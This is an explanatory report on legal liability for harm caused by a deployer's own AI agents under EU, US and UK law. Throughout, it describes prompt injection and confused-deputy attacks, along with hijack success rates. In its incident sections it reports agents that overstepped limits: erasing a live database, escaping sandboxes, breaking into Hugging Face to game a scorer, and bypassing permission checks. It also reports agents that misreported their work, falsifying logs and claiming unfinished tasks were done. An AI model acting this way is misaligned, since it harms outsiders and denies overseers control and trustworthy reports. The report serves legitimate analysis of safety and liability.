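# Whether legal robustness duties cover harm done by a deployer's own AI agents in the EU, the US and the UK

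## What does it mean for a company's own AI agent to be misused?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act through tools, accounts or other systems with little human direction. Businesses use agents to process refunds, approve purchases and repair software, which requires access to accounts, messages and other companies' systems. That access also lets an agent harm people outside the business. An outsider can take control of the agent, an employee can use it for a bad purpose, or the agent can do damage that nobody ordered while carrying out an ordinary task. Laws in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom require companies to make certain systems withstand errors, attacks or misuse. These requirements are robustness duties, even if the statute uses another name. It is unsettled how far these duties cover harm that a company's own agent does to outsiders,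 and who pays when they don't.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot can draft a damaging email, but a person still has to send it, whereas an agent can send it itself. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, makes the same distinction in *The Future of Agentic AI* between a tool that responds to queries and an agent that acts on behalf of users. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, lists what an agent needs in order to act: information to work from, a goal such as minimising a server's downtime, a model that selects the next action, tools, and permission to use them. Designers also set triggers, the conditions under which the agent starts work, so it can act without anyone at a keyboard.

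The permissions usually take the form of credentials, such as passwords, keys and login tokens, which the deployer supplies. The deployer is the company or person that uses the agent under its own authority. When the agent sends a request to a bank or a supplier's website, the receiving system checks that the credential is valid and carries out the request without any information about why the agent made it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two checks that are often conflated in this setting. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that requester may do this particular thing, for this person and this task. An agent can therefore hold a valid token and still lack authority for the act. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found few documented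 deployments that could reliably trace every consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human had delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

Audit logs can also fail to show that an agent was misused. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate". Anyone who loses money this way and later obtains the logs may find the deployer's account on every entry and no sign of the attacker.

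### The confused deputy

Computer scientists had a name for this problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and Tymshare's staff let it write to any file in the system directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the bills.

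The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters". It has authority from each and no way to keep the two authorities separate. Hardy also asked who was to blame. A lawyer would find it hard to blame a careless programmer, because the code that produced the output was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when someone gave the program an extra permission for a sensible reason.

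*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which a user lacks permission to access a resource, the agent has permission, and the agent opens the resource for the user anyway. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks the company's agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query and gives the employee the list.

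Hardy's remedy was to give a program a separate permission for each purpose and make it specify which one it was using. This works if the program can identify whose instruction it is following, and a language model often cannot. Attackers usually exploit this weakness through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Older software had a similar flaw in its database queries, which engineers fixed by strictly separating commands from data. David C argues that no such fix may exist for a language model,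 which is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The practical advice is to limit an agent, while it reads a stranger's message, to the privileges the deployer would give that stranger.

If the flaw is permanent, a robustness duty cannot sensibly require an agent to be immune to misuse, and the agent may still harm someone even when everyone responsible for it has been careful. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where a duty of care was owed. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne concludes that companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework for a risk that reasonable care does not remove.

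### Hijacking, insider misuse and unprompted misconduct

An agent is hijacked when an outsider makes it follow the outsider's instructions, typically through prompt injection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer but is often anonymous, abroad or without money, so an injured person will look to the companies that built or ran the agent. A court will then have to decide whether those companies had a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

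Insider misuse means that an employee or other authorised user of the deployer directs the agent to do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access for the purpose. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Like Hardy's user, that insider used a program to do something he had no permission to do himself. Other insiders misuse access that they are meant to have. A caretaker whose job includes turning the heating down may use the agent to turn it off out of spite, without exceeding his own permissions or the agent's. Security then has little to do with the legal difficulty, which is whether an employer is liable for an employee's deliberate wrong, known as vicarious liability, and whether the employer should have limited what one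 person could make the agent do.

Unprompted misconduct covers harmful acts that an agent takes, without being told to, while pursuing its assigned task. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a case at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a credential problem in a test environment. To get past it, the agent took a token for the company's cloud account from a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the volume that stored the live database. PocketOS, the deployer, was the first to be harmed. In an Australian case reported by Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the loss fell on a stranger. A man asked his agent to get him a place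 in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another customer's place.

When a company's own AI agent causes harm, there may be no person who meant any. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a risk that an agent will do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Brinsa objects to saying that agents "decide" and "go rogue", because this passes over how the software acquired the power to do damage. Weil's worry is strongest where liability depends on what someone intended, while Brinsa's objection carries more weight where it depends on care, since somebody left a powerful token within the agent's reach.

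The categories can be hard to tell apart afterwards. The Australian user asked for a place in a full class, which his agent had few honest ways to get, but he did not ask it to break in. An act that looks unprompted may also have been caused by a sentence hidden in a web page. If liability depends on the cause, the parties will argue about the logs, which the deployer usually holds.

### The parties, and an example

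Several companies are usually involved in one agent. A model provider develops the underlying AI model. An agent builder adds the instructions, tools and connections that turn the model into a working agent. Both are providers, meaning companies that develop a model or agent and supply it, or put it into use under their own name. The deployer runs the agent, and a user, often one of the deployer's employees, gives it tasks. An attacker is an outsider who tries to take control of the agent. The victim is a person or company outside the deployer that the agent harms. Lawyers often call the victim a third party, but in the robustness article of the EU's AI Act "third parties" are the attackers. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds and runs its own agent is both provider and deployer. Axios adds another role, the cloud company that hosts the model, and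 describes a case that no statute obviously settles, in which a business builds an agent on a free, openly published model and the agent harms another company.

We can compare the laws by applying them to one invented case. A property manager that looks after 300 flats has bought an AI agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. The agent reads the manager's email, controls the heating in all the flats and holds a login to a repair contractor's booking system. The contractor issued the login so that the manager could book repairs to its own flats. During a cold spell, the agent shuts off the heating and cancels the appointments of the contractor's other customers. One tenant falls ill from the cold, at a cost of €60,000. Frozen pipes burst and ruin €20,000 worth of tenants' belongings. The contractor loses €400,000 of business.

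The cause differs between three variants:

- In variant A an outsider sends the manager an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. This is hijacking.
- In variant B nobody gives a harmful order. The manager has set the agent a target for lower spending on heating and repairs, and the agent cuts off the one and clears the contractor's calendar to obtain cheap late slots for the other. This is unprompted misconduct.
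- In variant C an employee of the manager, with every right to use the agent, orders it to do both things. This is insider misuse.

The total loss is €480,000, of which the contractor bears €400,000. Nobody at the contractor was hurt and nothing it owns is broken. Lawyers call this kind of loss pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Whether a deleted booking counts as damaged property is open to argument.

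### Regulators, victims and prosecutors

A company can answer for the same event in three ways, the first of which is to an authority. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for what an agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if someone else designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Such a fine may make the property manager more careful, but it does not pay the tenant's medical bills. The CMA adds that a business may also have to compensate affected consumers, which could help the tenants. The contractor is a supplier, not a consumer, so it would have to seek compensation another way.

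Victims such as the tenant or the contractor can themselves sue for their losses under civil law. In most such claims they have to prove fault, but under strict liability the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that, as the law stands, American courts will probably not hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI useful to society. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, where norms are still forming. Members of Congress have proposed both fault-based and strict liability. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, as Stanciuc reports, and a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable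 care.

In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and it must usually prove a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent. The attacker had that intent in variant A, and the employee had it in variant C. In variant B a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who intended to interfere with the contractor's system. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that US consumer-protection liability extends to the acts of autonomous agents, while criminal hacking law may not. One incident can also lead to several kinds of legal action at the same time. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, which Axios read as a sign of scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

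### Protecting a system and protecting people from it

A robustness duty can protect a company against outsiders who hijack its AI agent without protecting people harmed by the company's own use of it. Similarly, a law requiring cars to have immobilisers protects owners against theft and may spare a few pedestrians from being hit by thieves, but it doesn't help a pedestrian hit by the owner. In *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya contrasts ordinary corporate security, which protects the organisation, with the EU and UK duties likely to apply to high-impact agents, which it describes as aimed mainly at risks to users and to people outside the provider.

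That describes the general purpose fairly, but the individual laws on the firm's list protect narrower things. The security article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, concerns the processing of personal data. It would matter if the agent leaked the tenants' bank details, but it is much less relevant to a tenant without heat. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, targets unauthorised access, manipulation and disruption. In variant A this protects the tenants too, because blocking the planted email also keeps the heating on. But in variant B nobody interfered with the agent, and in variant C the employee had authorised access, so a system that was secure against every intruder could still cut off the heating in 300 flats.

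Even a duty meant to protect outsiders may not entitle them to compensation. Legislators often let only a public authority enforce such a duty, so a victim who wants compensation must persuade a court either that the statute also creates a right to damages or that breaching it is evidence of negligence. The negligence argument is harder for the contractor, because courts are slower to recognise a duty of care against pure economic loss than against injury.

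## How often are agents hijacked or out of control, and what prevents it?

A tenant or contractor who sues for negligence will usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. AI developers now publish hijacking rates, which are relevant to both points. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for unprompted misconduct in ordinary business use. The best evidence of such misconduct is a series of incidents, above all the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

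### Measured rates of prompt injection

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the developer's tests of the new model published on September 1, gives some of the most detailed figures. One test used a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios and aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For other developers' models, the chance after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the most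 resistant model and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

Tests that use a fixed list of attacks don't measure how a model handles an attacker who rewrites attacks that fail. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security, so it ran further tests, two of them with an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once, with safeguards |
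|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Adaptive, newest version | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Adaptive | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter flags a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test without the extra safeguards, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. By passing requests to the older model, the filter exposed the agent to hijacking, which a deployer who had read only about the new model's resistance would not have expected.

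Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may reveal them. That is a fair point about an agent that a company builds for itself, but it is weaker for a product sold to hundreds of property managers, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

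Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in the company's October tests but 97.13% of indirect ones, which reach the agent through outside content. The security company PromptArmor tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

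The figures also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card gave 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic had changed part of the test set-up. A larger collection of attacks isn't always better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated.

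These tests measure how often attempted hijackings succeed, not how often criminals attempt them. Still, a business that deploys an agent today would struggle to argue that hijacking was unforeseeable. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to hijack agents.

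### Why a low rate can become a high one

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 87% after two hundred.

Because real attempts are not independent, the formula tends to overstate the danger. An earlier version of Gray Swan's coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 with safeguards on. At that rate, the formula predicts a breach in about 98% of scenarios over 200 attempts. The attacker breached 18 of 40, or 45%, because some scenarios were easy to breach and others withstood every attempt. That is still far higher than the success rate for a single attempt.

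Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email sent to a thousand property managers' agents would hijack one of them on average. Each manager could reasonably regard the risk from that email as remote, but the firm that sold them all the agent should expect a hijack among its customers.

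### Can anyone remove the flaw?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and OpenAI admitted the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had held an adaptive attacker to a 1% success rate, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

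By contrast, attackers had no success in some tests, including one of Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Such results are good news but weaker than they look. The September browser test found no breach in 110 scenarios, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be almost 3% by the usual statistical standard, and the attacks had been developed against an older model. A developer can therefore push the rate very low in one setting but cannot promise that it is zero, or that it will stay low in another setting. Safeguards that cut successful coding attacks by more than three quarters are still worth having, and a court could ask why a company left them off.

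### Precautions and who can take them

Giving the agent fewer powers protects against more causes of harm than any other precaution. In the example of the property manager, the heating system could have a minimum temperature that the agent has no permission to change, and the contractor could issue a login that reaches only the manager's own bookings. These two limits would have prevented almost all of the €480,000 loss, whether an outsider, an employee or nobody had ordered the harm. A filter against prompt injection would have helped only against the planted email. The contractor, who was the victim, had partial control over the login limit because it issued the login, and the manager's lawyers would certainly raise this.

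Separating untrusted content means preventing a stranger's text from working as a command. PYMNTS describes two of Microsoft's methods. One, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The other, FIDES, tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it, so safety does not rest on the model's judgement. The stricter approach can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards on each agent separately.

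Human approval requires an agent to wait for a person's agreement before a risky act. To reduce the number of approvals, OpenAI's coding tool has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission, then blocks them or asks the user. Approval protects outsiders only if the agent cannot avoid it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of a new model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with the checks switched off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task, so it is a mild form of unprompted misconduct.

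Monitoring means watching the agent work and being able to stop it, and logging means keeping a record of what it did. Monitoring may be getting harder. When testers asked the model to complete covert side tasks, Anthropic found it unusually good at doing so undetected, though the company treats this as weak evidence. Logging prevents little by itself, but without it a victim may never learn what caused the harm.

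Responsibility for these precautions falls on different companies:

| Precaution | Model provider | Agent builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Has little control | Lets customers grant access task by task | Chooses the accounts and powers the agent gets |
| Separating untrusted content | Trains the model to ignore commands in outside text | Designs the agent to keep that text apart | Chooses which inboxes and websites the agent reads |
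| Human approval | Has little control | Builds the pause into the agent | Decides which acts need approval, and whose |
| Monitoring | Filters requests on its own servers | Supplies alerts and a way to stop the agent | Assigns someone to respond to the alerts |
| Logging | Records requests to the model | Records each action and the instruction behind it | Keeps the records where the agent cannot alter them |

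A provider that publishes its model for anyone to download loses most of its control over monitoring, because the model no longer runs on its servers. A small deployer, by contrast, can restrict permissions and require approvals, but it can't make the model itself harder to manipulate.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had very few of these protections. The researchers set them up with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly published model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer, email, access to a chat server and unrestricted power to run commands, and could edit its own operating instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and were encouraged to try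 to break them.

The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, accepted false identities and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its entire email program and did not reliably check that the information was gone. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not, which matters to any deployer who supervises an agent by reading its reports.

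Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents withstood an attempt, such as a request to help forge an email. They looked for single counterexamples and report no failure rate. The participants were trying to cause trouble, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The study is useful for the law because of its setting. Laboratory benchmarks usually pose one short task, whereas these agents ran continuously and dealt with several people who had different rights over them, as a property manager's agent would. In many of the failures, the agent could not tell who was entitled to give it orders. A better model may make fewer such mistakes, but a builder can also check identities outside the model.

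### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of unprompted misconduct began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program through a given weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments without direct internet access, and could install software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI developed the models and ran the agents, so it was both provider and deployer. The victim, Hugging Face, had no part in the test.

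According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started in May during training. Agents whose tasks needed unavailable files left notes for one another in Artifactory, and on May 26 some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around that time. The main events came in June and July:

- On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to that run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
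- On July 4, heavy activity by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. On July 5, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt it with new restrictions.
- On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again and created a new message board.
- On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
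- From July 11 to July 13, agents used stolen credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
- On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led to a new investigation. On July 20, OpenAI connected the two events, informed Hugging Face and began containment.
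- On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

The agents ran their own commands in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and copied four of the company's private code repositories. They also obtained some private data and administrator access to part of its computing infrastructure. They went from one compromised process to control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They stored material in an account at another company and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

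METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but went ahead anyway.

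Agents also developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. Investigators found at least small traces of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that agents altered some action logs but not the source of the transcripts, and rarely seemed to aim at deceiving people. Even harmless tests of this kind are a reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them, since a victim may need those logs as evidence.

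The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their investigation and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how far the break-in went, so the account of both comes largely from OpenAI.

That account supports both sides of an argument about reasonable care. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. But many agents had shared one credential, and the package store gave them a path out of their sandboxes. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, its standard product instructions and surrounding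 software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The June alert is the hardest fact for OpenAI to defend, because its staff already knew what these agents were doing and did not need to predict what AI agents might do.

OpenAI's changes since then follow the precautions listed above. It has restricted network access, isolated risky agents more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. It is also building tools to shut down whole classes of tests at once.

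The incident involved thousands of agents working on hacking tasks with safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent, such as a property manager's, will misbehave. But the agents misbehaved for a more familiar reason, which is that those with no legitimate way to succeed looked for another way, much as the Australian user's agent did when the fitness class was full. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. A deployer can reduce this risk by setting targets that the agent can reach honestly and by letting it report failure without penalty, instead of, for example, demanding ever lower spending on heating.

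### Other incidents

METR has documented 44 incidents in which large developers' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside experts lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 44 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed in total.

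Anthropic's September card also reports that an outside tester saw Fable 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The tester then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same method, apparently unnoticed at the time. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

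In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators at OpenAI called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent another such attack as agents become more capable. If they are right, a company's agents will sometimes harm outsiders even if it follows every precaution listed here, and since the summer of 2026 the company cannot claim it had no warning.

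## Does the EU AI Act's robustness duty cover a deployer's own agent?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them robust and secure. It fairly clearly covers the hijacking of a high-risk agent, less clearly covers misconduct that nobody prompted, and hardly covers an employee's deliberate misuse. The duty starts only in December 2027 and gives victims no right to compensation. It applies only to systems with certain sensitive uses, which probably don't include the property manager's heating agent.

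### Errors and attacks

For robustness, Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers cybersecurity, requires systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. It also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, such as corrupting the training data or feeding the model inputs designed to cause errors.

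The most detailed analysis of the two paragraphs is Nolte, Rateike and Finck's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They read robustness as concerning unintentional causes of failure and cybersecurity as concerning intentional ones. They object that the Act "artificially splits" what is a single concept in the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which covers threats to computer systems and the people they affect whether or not anyone intended them. EU ethics guidelines of 2019 treated resilience to attack as part of robustness, and the Commission did not separate the two until its first draft of the AI Act.

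The cause of a failure therefore affects how much the provider must do. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, with protections appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Only paragraph 4, which covers errors, mentions organisational measures such as staff procedures. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for errors is stricter because providers have more control over errors than over attackers. This distinction is difficult to apply to agents because it is often unclear afterwards whether a hidden instruction caused the harm.

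Neither standard requires perfection. Other articles take account of the state of the art and allow some remaining risk, so a successful hijacking does not by itself prove a breach. A provider would find it harder to show that it had complied if its agent was hijacked by an attack that comparable agents resist.

### Hijacking, a spending target and a malicious employee

Suppose for now that the heating agent is high-risk. In variant A, the sender of the planted email has no right to direct the agent but changes what it does, so paragraph 5 fits well. The provider might reply that the model had no fault to exploit, since following text is what language models do. Nolte and colleagues propose a test that answers this objection, under which a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when a program with human-written rules replaced the model. Such a program would not obey a sentence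 hidden in an email, so prompt injection meets this test.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the list of attacks in paragraph 5 fits agents poorly. They say it concentrates on tampering with data, models and inputs, and overlooks attackers who exploit agents to carry out a plan over time or to combine harmless steps into a harmful result. This criticism matters less in variant A, where one malicious input causes the harm, and the list is not exhaustive anyway.

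In variant B, nobody attacked the agent, so the provider's duty depends on whether cutting off the heating to meet a spending target was an "error" under paragraph 4. Gardhouse and colleagues read the paragraph as mainly about technical faults and regard the pursuit of goals in unintended ways as largely outside it. On that reading, cutting off the heating was probably not an error, because the agent reduced spending as instructed.

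There is a good case for a wider reading. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes robustness as resilience to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour that results from a system's limitations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Recitals do not bind courts, but the EU's Court of Justice often relies on them. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Leaving tenants in the cold is not the intended purpose of a heating agent, so the agent failed by that measure.

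The contractor's position is weaker. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A tenant's illness clearly falls within that list, but it is not obvious that €400,000 in lost bookings does. The contractor could still invoke the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

In variant C, the employee who gives the order is authorised to use the agent and exploits no vulnerability, so paragraph 5 does not apply. Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from interaction with people, but an agent that carries out a clear order has not obviously made an error.

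Gardhouse and colleagues build on the analysis by Nolte and colleagues but use "robustness" more broadly, to include a system's ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around its safeguards. Including users goes further than the wording of paragraph 5. It is easiest to defend for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to bypass its safety limits, because an employee's permission to use an agent does not include permission to disable its limits. Nolte and colleagues also place jailbreaks under cybersecurity. But the employee in variant C doesn't need a jailbreak, because the agent has no limit that stops it from turning off the heating.

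### Can a company's own agent be an "unauthorised third party"?

An agent can also damage another of its deployer's AI systems. Suppose the property manager uses a separate system to assess flat applicants' creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The manager tells its agent to fill empty flats quickly. The agent finds a login and changes the scoring system's settings to reject anyone whose file would take time to check. Some applicants wrongly lose a flat. Paragraph 5 required the scoring system's provider to protect the system against unauthorised third parties, but it is unclear whether the agent was one.

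The argument that the duty covers the agent relies on what the agent had permission to do. The manager authorised it to handle lettings, not to rewrite the scoring rules, and a working login does not give it that authority. The duty's purpose also supports this reading, since a rejected applicant suffers equally whether the interference came from inside or outside the company. The Cybersecurity Act's definition of a threat covers any potentially harmful "circumstance, event or action", regardless of who is behind it.

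The argument against coverage starts from the word "party", which elsewhere in the Act means a person or an organisation. For example, the amended Article 25 refers to a third party that supplies AI tools or components. An agent is software that the manager runs under its own authority, and the manager is not a third party to its own scoring system. "Attempts" also suggests that someone meant to interfere, and nobody did here.

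The other side could cite Article 25, but it only weakly supports treating the deployer's agent as an intruder. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise that article as applying to "distributors, importers, deployers or other third parties", which implies that a deployer is a third party in relation to the provider. If the same were true in Article 15, the only remaining question would be whether the manager had authorised the change. The support is weak because Article 25 does not treat a deployer who alters a system as an attacker, and in some cases makes the deployer the system's new provider, with a provider's duties.

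The better view is that an agent is not a party, and that the answer depends on who, if anyone, directed it. If an outsider hijacked the agent, the outsider is the unauthorised third party and the agent is the means of attack. If an employee with no rights over the scoring system directed it, the employee was unauthorised, but a court would have to decide whether a company's own staff can be third parties to its systems. If nobody directed it, paragraph 4 fits better, because it expressly covers problems arising from interaction with "other systems".

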